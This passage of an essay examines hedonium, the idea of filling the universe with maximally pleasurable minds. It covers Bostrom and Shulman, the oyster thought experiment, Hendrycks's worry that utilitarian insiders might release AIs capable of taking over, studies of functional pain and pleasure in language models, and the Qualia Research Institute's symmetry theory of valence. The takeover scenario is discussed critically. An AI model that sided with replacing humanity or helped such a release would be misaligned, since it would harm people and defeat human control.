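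The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014), argues that Bostrom's preserve is much harder to justify than it looks. Choosing it affects only what happens in the Milky Way. The hedonium elsewhere would exist either way, so it can't justify the choice, any more than the survival of seven billion other people justifies a murder. In Häggström's illustration, the preserve might support 10²⁴ thriving beings where hedonium would support 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve but doesn't see how anyone who chooses it can claim to give morality great weight.

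Häggström is right if classical utilitarianism is certainly true. Shulman and Bostrom have a better defence, which is that we might be wrong about it. Someone who is unsure whether pleasure is all that matters has a moral reason to guard against being wrong, and giving up 0.01% is a small sacrifice. But the same reasoning can support a much larger share. One commenter on the EA Forum post wanted a great deal of matter to become art, culture and varied conscious beings, and refused to hand over 99.9999% of the universe to people who wanted only hedonium, so being left alone in one galaxy would not be a compromise for someone with that view.

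To enforce the border, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They recognise that this might itself be objectionable, since many people would oppose engineering human children to consent to a settlement made before their birth.

### Oysters and boredom

A much older thought experiment challenges the idea that pleasures simply add up. In the 1920s the Cambridge philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a creature with an oyster's dim consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. If it lived long enough, its life would contain more value than any finite human life. Roger Crisp later turned this into a choice between living as the composer Joseph Haydn and living as an oyster that feels a mild, unvarying pleasure for as long as you like. If Haydn gets 1,000 units of pleasure a year for 77 years and the oyster gets one unit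 a year, the oyster's total exceeds Haydn's after 77,000 years.

An advocate of hedonium can reply that it would be ecstatic, not dim, but the argument doesn't guarantee this. As Knutsson points out, classical utilitarians want the largest sum of pleasure, which isn't the same as the greatest intensity. If faint pleasures took fewer resources per unit, the best use of the universe would be to fill it with minds like the oyster's. If instead no quantity of the oyster's pleasure could equal Haydn's, then pleasures don't all add up on a single scale, and the case for hedonium can't rely on multiplying them. McTaggart accepted that enough of the oyster's pleasure would outweigh Haydn's, and he distrusted people's revulsion at this conclusion. His position is at least consistent, and people do lack a reliable sense of how long 77,000 years is.

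The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that hedonium leaves out much of what people value, including friendship, discovery and novelty. He argues that losing even one such value could ruin the future. For example, a civilization that kept nearly all human values but lost the dislike of repetition might find its best experience and replay it forever. According to LessWrong's entry on hedonium, some people think an AI that filled the universe with it would be doing well, while others take its undesirability as evidence that our values don't all reduce to happiness.

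The LessWrong article *Hedonium is AI Alignment* answers that we confuse what we want with its usual signs. Someone who has only ever seen $1 bills will choose the bigger of two piles of money, even when the smaller pile consists of $100 bills. On this view, variety is a sign of pleasure in the same way that a pile's size is a sign of its value. We prefer five seconds at a beach and five at a waterfall to ten seconds at the beach because we imagine the change adding pleasure, and so we count that pleasure twice. The article concludes that, judged by total pleasure alone, a lifetime of staring at a wall in perfect bliss is better than an ordinary happy life.

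This is a fair warning about imagined cases, but the positive argument is weaker. Its premise is that a description of the experiences in a situation is a complete description of the situation, and its conclusion is that the value of a whole is just the sum of the value of its moments. But a complete description of someone's experiences would also show whether they were all the same, so a person can accept the premise and still care about variety.

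Theron Pummer (2017) gives hedonists a better reply by challenging pluralists, who think that well-being has several ingredients. A life could contain a colossal amount of pleasure and almost no knowledge or friendship. If enough pleasure can make up for what is missing, hedonium may be the best outcome even by pluralist standards. If it can't, pluralists have to limit how much pleasure can contribute, or accept that a tiny difference in some other good can make an enormous difference to how well the whole life goes. Both options are awkward, but they may be easier to accept than a universe of identical beings staring at walls, and the first is close to what many people already believe.

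### What would count as hedonium

In *Hedonium's semantic problem*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) asks how anyone could tell whether they had actually made hedonium. He starts with a program that keeps a counter labelled "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeats that it is ultimately happy. If the English words for happiness and suffering swapped meanings, the same program would describe ultimate misery, so the label evidently does nothing to make the program happy.

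Armstrong thinks a symbol gets its meaning from its connections with the world and with the rest of the mind. A real memory, for instance, requires a system that can store, retrieve and use memories. A system with real expectations has to be capable of surprise, which is difficult for a program that runs identically a trillion times. Genuine hedonium may therefore need much more machinery than Bostrom's stripped-down reward circuits. Armstrong probably wouldn't object to a universe of rich, varied and extremely happy agents, but he doubts that "hedonium" is a good name for them.

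The argument is stronger against hedonium made from very simple systems than against hedonium in general. It shows what a system needs before we can say that it remembers or expects something, but bare pleasure might not need memory or expectation. An engineer could also copy the relevant processes from a blissful brain without being able to define happiness, but would have to know which details to keep. Armstrong argues that leaving out a detail that seems to do nothing could change what the copy is.

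### Hendrycks's warning

In September 2026 the idea became part of a dispute about who should build AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies could endanger humanity. If AIs can feel more pleasure per watt than humans can, then a view that counts all beings equally favours giving them everything. Such AIs would be examples of Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature so good at turning resources into welfare that utilitarians must give it everyone else's share.

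Hendrycks worries about what utilitarians in the industry would do if they had to choose between guaranteed human survival and a near-maximum sum of well-being. He doesn't claim that they want people dead, and he allows that perhaps none of the influential ones would endorse extinction. But if voters decided to keep humans in control of society permanently, a utilitarian might see this as throwing away nearly all the value of the future, and release AIs capable of taking over. Hendrycks calls the influence of utilitarianism an insider threat, and wants the US government to block it once AI research depends less on individual researchers. He also notes that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. If humans vanished and blissful AIs inherited the universe, only the second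 kind of disaster would have happened.

Hendrycks relies on estimates from Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. Critch guesses that roughly one in ten people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AIs to be morally better than us, and another 5% or so because they expect AIs to be fitter to survive. These figures don't come from a survey. They also concern AI professionals in general, so we can't infer from them how common the attitude is among company leaders. And someone who isn't a utilitarian can still think AIs will be morally superior because they are wiser or kinder.

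Hendrycks also writes that AI models are beginning to behave as if they feel pain and pleasure. His source is probably a 2026 paper on AI well-being that he wrote with Richard Ren and others. According to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), Ren's team put models through many kinds of conversation, including dull clerical tasks, creative work and users in distress, then asked them to report on the experience. The reports formed a more coherent ranking in larger models. Ren's team call what they measured "functional" pleasure and pain, and take no position on whether the models are conscious.

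Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested for effects on choice in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, giving models a game in which scoring points could bring a stated amount of pain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models each showed at least one trade-off in which most responses gave up points once the stated pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided the pain however mild it was. *The Pain Axis* (2026) identifies a pattern of activity inside a model that separates sentences about pain from matched controls, and tests how adding that pattern while the model processes neutral prompts changes its output. These results support the "behave as if" claim, but they would also be expected of a system that had learned from human writing how creatures in pain behave, so they give only slight support to Hendrycks's utility monsters.

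Effective altruists who discussed the essay online replied that a badly aligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals rather than fill the universe with bliss, so even someone who wanted happy successors would first have to solve alignment. This is a good reason for caution, but a limited one. In the invented example, hedonium is worth 1,000 times the human future, so a utilitarian needs only a net chance of just over 0.1% that the AI is benevolent. A better reason is that waiting could raise that chance. Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that standard utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, because a delay would sacrifice little compared with losing the whole future. This argument doesn't cover the case Hendrycks describes, in which human control looks permanent and waiting no longer helps.

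The same critics pointed out that effective altruists are almost obsessively concerned with preventing human extinction, and that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in charge because AIs might feel nothing, or might suffer. One of them also objected that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as a refutation, since impartiality would have required slave owners to free their slaves, and they wouldn't have liked that either. The comparison is uncomfortable, but the principle Hendrycks describes might require everyone's death, while slave owners could survive abolition.

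As an alternative, he offers eigenism, which weights concern for others by how closely connected they are to us. A parent may then care more for a child than for a stranger, and humanity needn't give way to happier machines. Critics replied that people often feel closer to others of their own sex or race. Hendrycks denies that eigenism supports racism, but one critic noted that a table in *Eigenism* (2026) seems to give the family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Eigenism also may not reliably favour humans over machines. Shulman and Bostrom had already observed that we could have closer social ties with the AIs that advise and assist us than with people on the other side of the world.

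## The Qualia Research Institute's search for what makes experience pleasant

Anyone who wanted to build hedonium would have to know which physical systems feel pleasure, and how much. The Qualia Research Institute is trying to find out. "Qualia" is philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Michael Johnson, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson and Romeo Stevens founded the institute and were using its name by 2017.

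The Qualia Research Institute's *PrincipiaQualia* argues that valence matters because we can hardly work out how to treat sentient creatures well without knowing what makes their experiences good or bad. Johnson also doubted the usual plan for making AI friendly, which was to let it learn human values by watching people. Human values are vague and inconsistent, and a system that learns from examples can easily draw the wrong lesson. An objective measure of valence would avoid some of these problems, but only if valence is the right thing to aim at.

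Not all the founders hold that only feelings matter. Gómez-Emilsson (2017), in *Quantifying Bliss*, rates an experience by whether it feels good, makes you productive and makes you more ethical, but tries to measure only the first. Johnson presents his theory as a description of what valence is, not as an ethical theory, so it could be true even if hedonism is false. He says some of his colleagues are committed hedonistic utilitarians, but he considers himself closer to virtue ethics, which puts good character at the centre of morality.

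### From experience to symmetry

The theory comes from Johnson's *Principia Qualia*, a short book written in 2016, which starts from qualia formalism, the assumption that every experience has an exact mathematical description. Each feature of an experience, and each relation between features, would correspond to one in some mathematical object. For example, orange looks more like red than like blue, so the point for orange might lie closer to the point for red. Johnson took the goal of finding such a description from integrated information theory, in which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi tries to calculate a system's consciousness from its causal structure. Johnson thinks Tononi's aim is right, though his equations may be wrong.

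Gómez-Emilsson (2020), in *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, compares consciousness to electromagnetism. Lightning and magnets seemed barely related until physicists found four equations that covered both. By contrast, biologists looked for a vital essence in living things and found only complicated chemistry. The institute is betting that consciousness will turn out like electromagnetism.

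Johnson's next assumption is valence realism, the claim that every experience has a definite, objective valence. He argues that people behave as if some experiences really are better than others, even when the difference is tiny. They do, but they could compare experiences without each one having an exact value. Gómez-Emilsson describes someone who is enjoying a concert, needs the toilet and has just broken up with their boyfriend. He thinks there is still an overall answer to whether this person is having a good time. Perhaps there is, but it could also be a rough judgement they make only when asked.

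If both assumptions hold, some property of the mathematical object must correspond to valence. Johnson thinks valence pervades a whole experience, is simple, has no parts and matters a great deal to us, so he looked for a mathematical property with the same features. He also looked for things that feel better than evolution would lead us to expect. Music is much more pleasant than its apparent usefulness to our ancestors would explain, and a little dissonance can ruin it, so he suspects that music acts directly on whatever pleasure fundamentally is.

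Johnson concluded that the property is symmetry. According to his symmetry theory of valence (STV), the more symmetrical the mathematical object that describes an experience, the more pleasant the experience. The Qualia Research Institute's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents this as a law of nature that holds for every conscious system. A cake needn't be symmetrical to be enjoyable, because eating it activates the brain's pleasure centres, which on this theory tune the rest of the brain into harmony.

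Johnson's clues narrow the search, but he admits that they don't single out symmetry. They also don't show whether harmony is pleasure or only tends to cause it.

### Squares and rectangles

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves it looking the same. A square has eight: four rotations (counting the one that does nothing) and four reflections. A rectangle with unequal sides has four. STV doesn't imply that squares are happier than rectangles, because a shape on paper doesn't describe anyone's experience.

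The comparison does point to a real difficulty, though. Doubling every horizontal distance in a square produces a rectangle. No information is lost, since halving the distances restores the square, but half the symmetries are gone. If several mathematical objects can describe the same experience equally well, STV gives no definite valence until someone specifies the right one. Johnson expects a mature physics of consciousness to settle the choice. Until then, the institute suggests preferring the object that requires the least processing of the brain data. It also thinks plausible candidates are unlikely to differ dramatically in symmetry, but this is hard to know without a worked example.

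Johnson restated the theory in a 2023 paper, after he had left the institute. He made the number of symmetries the official measure but conceded that nobody may be able to calculate it for the foreseeable future. Moving one point can destroy a symmetry, so large objects tend to have few. But large objects may have more dimensions, which allow more kinds of symmetry, and Johnson doesn't know which effect is stronger.

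One critic had complained earlier that he couldn't think of any interesting symmetry of a brain or an experience. He pointed out that reflecting a brain from front to back puts the frontal lobe where the visual areas were. Johnson replied that STV is about the future mathematical description of experience, not about anatomy. He accepted that it is a "dependent formalism", which relies on a theory of consciousness that doesn't exist yet. STV is therefore a proposal about what a future theory will contain, and not yet a formula.

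In the meantime Johnson suggested measuring the compressibility of brain states, because a regular pattern takes less information to describe than an irregular one. All else being equal, pleasant states should be easier to compress. Yet Gómez-Emilsson expects some of the worst experiences to be almost perfectly regular too, with a few flaws that cause terrible dissonance, so they would compress nearly as well as bliss. If he is right, compressibility might distinguish intense experiences from dull ones, but it couldn't reliably show whether an intense experience was pleasant or painful.

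### Scoring a brain

Gómez-Emilsson proposed a more specific measure, based on the work of the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy. When a metal plate covered in sand vibrates, the sand gathers into patterns, each of which belongs to one of the plate's natural frequencies. Atasoy looks for similar patterns in the brain. Johnson's 2018 essay *A future for neuroscience* describes the method:

1. Use brain scans to map the connections in a particular brain.
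2. Calculate the patterns in which waves of activity would naturally settle on that map. These are its connectome-specific harmonic waves.
3. Estimate which mixture of the waves best reproduces the activity recorded by fMRI, a scan that tracks blood oxygen.

Gómez-Emilsson then scores the mixture for noise, dissonance and consonance. Activity that the waves can't reproduce counts as noise. Two waves with close but unequal frequencies count as dissonant, like two piano strings slightly out of tune, and the strength of the dissonance depends on the weaker wave. The remaining interaction between waves counts as consonance.

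Suppose a brain has three waves, with frequencies of 10, 11 and 20 cycles per second and powers of 6, 4 and 3. Another 2 units of activity are noise. For simplicity, assume that any two waves within 2 cycles per second of each other clash completely.

| Pair | Power of the weaker wave | Consonance | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 and 20 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 11 and 20 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
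| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Now retune the second wave from 11 to 15. Nothing clashes any more, so consonance rises to 10 and dissonance falls to zero, and Gómez-Emilsson would predict that the person feels much better. (His actual method would also compare the waves' spatial patterns, use a graded measure of dissonance, and report each score across a range of frequencies.)

The example also shows a weakness in the method, because retuning the wave from 15 to 17 leaves the score unchanged, even though 10, 15 and 20 form a regular series and 10, 17 and 20 don't. The method penalises pairs of frequencies that nearly match and counts all other pairs as harmonious. A brain with one pure wave would have no pairs, and so no consonance, despite being as regular as possible. A better formula could probably fix this, but these cases suggest that the score differs from the symmetry it is meant to measure.

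Gómez-Emilsson made falsifiable predictions. Consonance should correlate with pleasure, dissonance with suffering, and noise with emotional numbness. MDMA should produce strong high-frequency consonance and little dissonance, while common antidepressants should reduce both and add noise.

### Waiting for a test

In 2019 Johnson gave STV roughly an 80% chance of being true and hoped that research partnerships would confirm or refute it within a year. When a sceptic challenged the figure, he called it a bit glib and broke it down. He gave qualia formalism at least an 80% chance of being true, STV a 95% chance if formalism is true, and the brain-wave score a 70% chance of being a good stand-in for symmetry in humans. Multiplying the first two gives 76% for STV, and multiplying all three gives about 53% for the three claims together. Both figures are still very high for a theory that nobody had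 tested.

The institute planned to begin testing in 2021, using recordings of people who had taken psychedelics and of meditators in jhana, a state of deep absorption that can be intensely blissful. That year, Johnson hoped to have a paper under review within six months, and Gómez-Emilsson hoped to publish results on meditation in 2022. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a decisive test of STV or a study showing that the consonance score tracks how good or bad people feel.

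In 2021, a critic with a background in neuroscience asked why the institute hadn't done the obvious experiment of scanning people while they did things that made them feel peaceful or miserable, to see whether the score changed. She also saw no reason why synchrony should feel good, since the brain uses asynchrony to keep similar memories apart. Johnson answered that brain imaging is messy and the institute was short of money. He rejected her cheaper suggestion, recording electrical activity from the scalp with EEG, because it can't locate the sources of the activity precisely enough. But the institute was analysing EEG recordings of jhana, so it presumably thought they could reveal something. Johnson's reasons justify a delay, but they give little reason to be confident in the theory.

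Gómez-Emilsson's favourite evidence is an EEG study of jhana by other researchers. He reports that it found smooth, repeating patterns, including seizure-like activity with a harmonic structure that ordinary seizures lack. STV would predict this. But meditators in jhana are also still, silent and concentrating on very little, and any of these could make brain activity more regular. A better comparison would include people who are just as still and absorbed but feel neutral or bad.

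Atasoy's method has had more success than STV. Researchers have used the harmonics of the brain's wiring to distinguish anaesthesia and severe brain injury from the effects of LSD and ketamine. But those results concern whether and how people are conscious, not how good they feel.

Johnson also proposed stimulating the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, with magnetic pulses at harmonious frequencies such as 1, 2, 4 and 6 cycles per second. If STV is right, this should feel much better than slightly different frequencies such as 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and 6.02. Gómez-Emilsson wants to induce harmony while blocking the pleasure centres, which should still feel good, and to activate the pleasure centres while disrupting harmony, which should not. His experiment would be the most informative, because it could distinguish STV from the ordinary view that activity in the pleasure centres produces pleasure.

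Even then, a negative result might not refute the theory, because Johnson could blame the brain-wave score, in which he had only 70% confidence, and keep the claim about symmetry. A positive result might show only that healthy brains regulate themselves by moving toward harmony, a possibility Johnson has discussed under another name.

Gómez-Emilsson says he was sceptical of STV himself until about three years of thinking, meditation and "exotic high-energy experiences" convinced him. One reader replied that this sounded like a demand to become more suggestible. The complaint is a little harsh, since unusual experiences can suggest good hypotheses. But someone who spends years looking for harmony in pleasant states will probably find it, so his testimony can't replace an experiment.

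Some other work from the institute's circle doesn't depend on STV. The index of Qualia Computing, the blog where Gómez-Emilsson publishes, lists articles on using the psychedelic DMT to treat cluster headaches, which are attacks of extreme pain around one eye. If DMT stops the attacks, patients benefit whether or not STV is correct.

### Rocks and dark rooms

Jessica Taylor, who reviewed *Principia Qualia* at length, thought Johnson's list of problems that a theory of consciousness must solve was a good start, but found his answer about valence exasperating. She thought he jumped from physics to feelings without explaining the levels in between. If physical symmetry were treated as the symmetry of experience, a uniform rock would count as happy. Johnson can reply that STV applies only to systems that have experiences, and he told Taylor that symmetry often appears at several scales at once,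 which might connect the levels. The first reply answers the rock objection only if we already know that rocks feel nothing, so STV can't be applied to unfamiliar systems without a separate theory of which things are conscious.

Taylor also worried about maximizing symmetry, because she values interesting experiences, and these seem closer to complexity than to simplicity. She mentioned the "dark room problem": a brain whose only goal was to avoid surprise could sit in a dark room forever. Qualia Computing's *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (2021) separates STV from theories that equate pleasure with successful prediction. On this account, valence depends on how brain activity is physically organised, and evolution merely used it to help us predict things. Gómez-Emilsson adds that boredom works as an "anti-symmetry" mechanism, which stops us from gazing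 at the same cathedral forever. This explains why people leave dark rooms but doesn't answer Taylor's worry about value, because an engineer who wanted maximum pleasure would remove the boredom.

### The dispute with functionalism

Many people who worry about digital minds, including Brian Tomasik, are functionalists, who hold that what a system feels depends on what it computes or does, not on what it is made of. Tomasik thinks "consciousness" is a loose word for many processes, as "life" is. In his view, we have to decide whether a digital mind counts as conscious, just as we have to decide whether a rock that people eat on counts as a table.

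In 2017 Johnson argued that this makes it impossible to settle disagreements about suffering. Tomasik believes that animals suffer a great deal, while Yudkowsky, whose view of consciousness is similar, is confident that they don't. Johnson asked what could show that either of them is wrong if there is no fact of the matter. Tomasik's answer is that we can weigh our feelings of empathy, principles against discrimination and the findings of cognitive science, much as we do when we argue about justice. That is a reasonable way to make decisions, but two careful people might still never agree about a suffering machine. Johnson finds that possibility intolerable, though Tomasik accepts it.

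Johnson's other main objection is that there is no objective fact about which computation a thing performs. Someone could shake a bag of popcorn and, with a sufficiently contrived code, match the popcorn's movements to the steps of a program that simulates someone being tortured. Under other codes, the same movements simulate nothing of the kind. So if computation creates feeling, there is no objective fact about whether anyone was tortured.

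A functionalist can answer that a system really computes something only if it would also have handled other inputs correctly. A calculator that adds 2 and 3 would also have given the right answer for 4 and 5, whereas the popcorn's code would have to be rewritten for every new shake. This reply works better against the popcorn example than against cases where two sensible descriptions compete. But Johnson has a similar problem. He needs one correct mathematical description of each experience, just as the functionalist needs one correct description of each computation, and so far neither has a rule for finding it.

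Another sceptic told Johnson that even successful predictions wouldn't change his mind, because he could keep the mathematics and drop the claim that experience is a basic part of reality. Johnson agreed, but thought the sceptic would then lose the way of thinking that had produced the predictions. Experiments alone may therefore never settle their argument.

### Why a computer might not be one subject

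The institute and Pearce both think digital computers can't be conscious subjects. Their doubts centre on the binding problem, the question of how separate processes in the brain combine into a single experience. When you watch a red ball bounce, different parts of your brain process its colour, shape, movement and sound, yet you have one experience of a bouncing ball.

A digital computer works through a vast number of separate switching operations. In principle, people passing notes could replace the switches, as in an old thought experiment in which each person on Earth acts as one neuron. The notes could take years to reproduce a single second of thought, and it is hard to believe that passing them would create one extra mind, spread across the planet, that sees a red ball. Pearce concludes that even if the smallest parts of matter have some faint feeling, a computer never combines them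 into a subject, and he suspects that brains do so through quantum effects. Johnson has been more interested in the brain's electromagnetic field, which is physically continuous and might be complex enough to contain a whole experience.

If they are right, the digital hedonium that Shulman and Bostrom imagine would be worthless, and so would a plan to upload people into computers for their own benefit. But computer chips have electromagnetic fields too, so the argument from the electromagnetic field doesn't show that computers feel nothing. Johnson's reasoning suggests that a computer's feelings, if it had any, would depend on its circuits and not on the program it was running, which would make its reports of happiness or pain unreliable.

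Functionalists think colour and movement belong to one experience because the brain can use them together, to catch the ball or to describe it later, and a computer could do the same. They can also imagine surgeons replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. You would still say that you saw a single red ball, and it seems strange that your experience could lose its unity without your noticing. Neither side has an experiment that settles the matter. Pearce's denial that computers can suffer is therefore a risky basis for policy, because if he is wrong, people could create an enormous amount of suffering without realising it.

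Other admirers of STV don't share the institute's doubts. The Center for Sentience's *The 2026 Program* aims to formalise the link between symmetry and pleasure and to work out how a digital system could meet the theory's conditions. It acknowledges that such systems may feel nothing.

### Whether perfect bliss would be conscious

Johnson noticed an awkward result of combining STV with integrated information theory. Tononi measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which is high when a system's parts vary but depend strongly on one another. A perfectly symmetrical system has little room for variety, so as symmetry nears its maximum, Φ should fall rapidly, and perhaps consciousness with it. Johnson thought this fitted the way time seems to shrink when people are absorbed in something they enjoy.

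This would change the target for someone who wants to maximize pleasure. As an invented example, let *s* be symmetry on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that pleasantness equals *s* while the amount of consciousness equals 1 − *s*. Total pleasure is then *s*(1 − *s*), which is greatest when *s* is 0.5 and zero when *s* is 1. If consciousness instead stays high until symmetry is nearly complete, say as 1 − *s*¹⁰, the best value of *s* is about 0.79. Perfect symmetry yields no pleasure in either case, but the best level of symmetry depends on how consciousness declines as symmetry increases, which nobody knows.

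The conflict may not be real. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that Tononi's mathematics assigns some simple networks far more consciousness than a human brain, so Φ is a doubtful guide to consciousness. Taylor thinks a high Φ isn't enough for consciousness but might still be necessary. Gómez-Emilsson expects the most blissful states to contain almost no information, and says that psychedelics can produce extremely intense moments that are nearly empty of information. If he is right, symmetry doesn't have to extinguish experience.

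His evidence comes mostly from what people remember. A state with almost no content would leave little to remember, and people might describe the calm before and after a gap in experience as part of the bliss. Until researchers can tell an intense but empty experience from such a gap, an engineer who followed STV to its limit couldn't know whether the result was the greatest possible pleasure or no experience.
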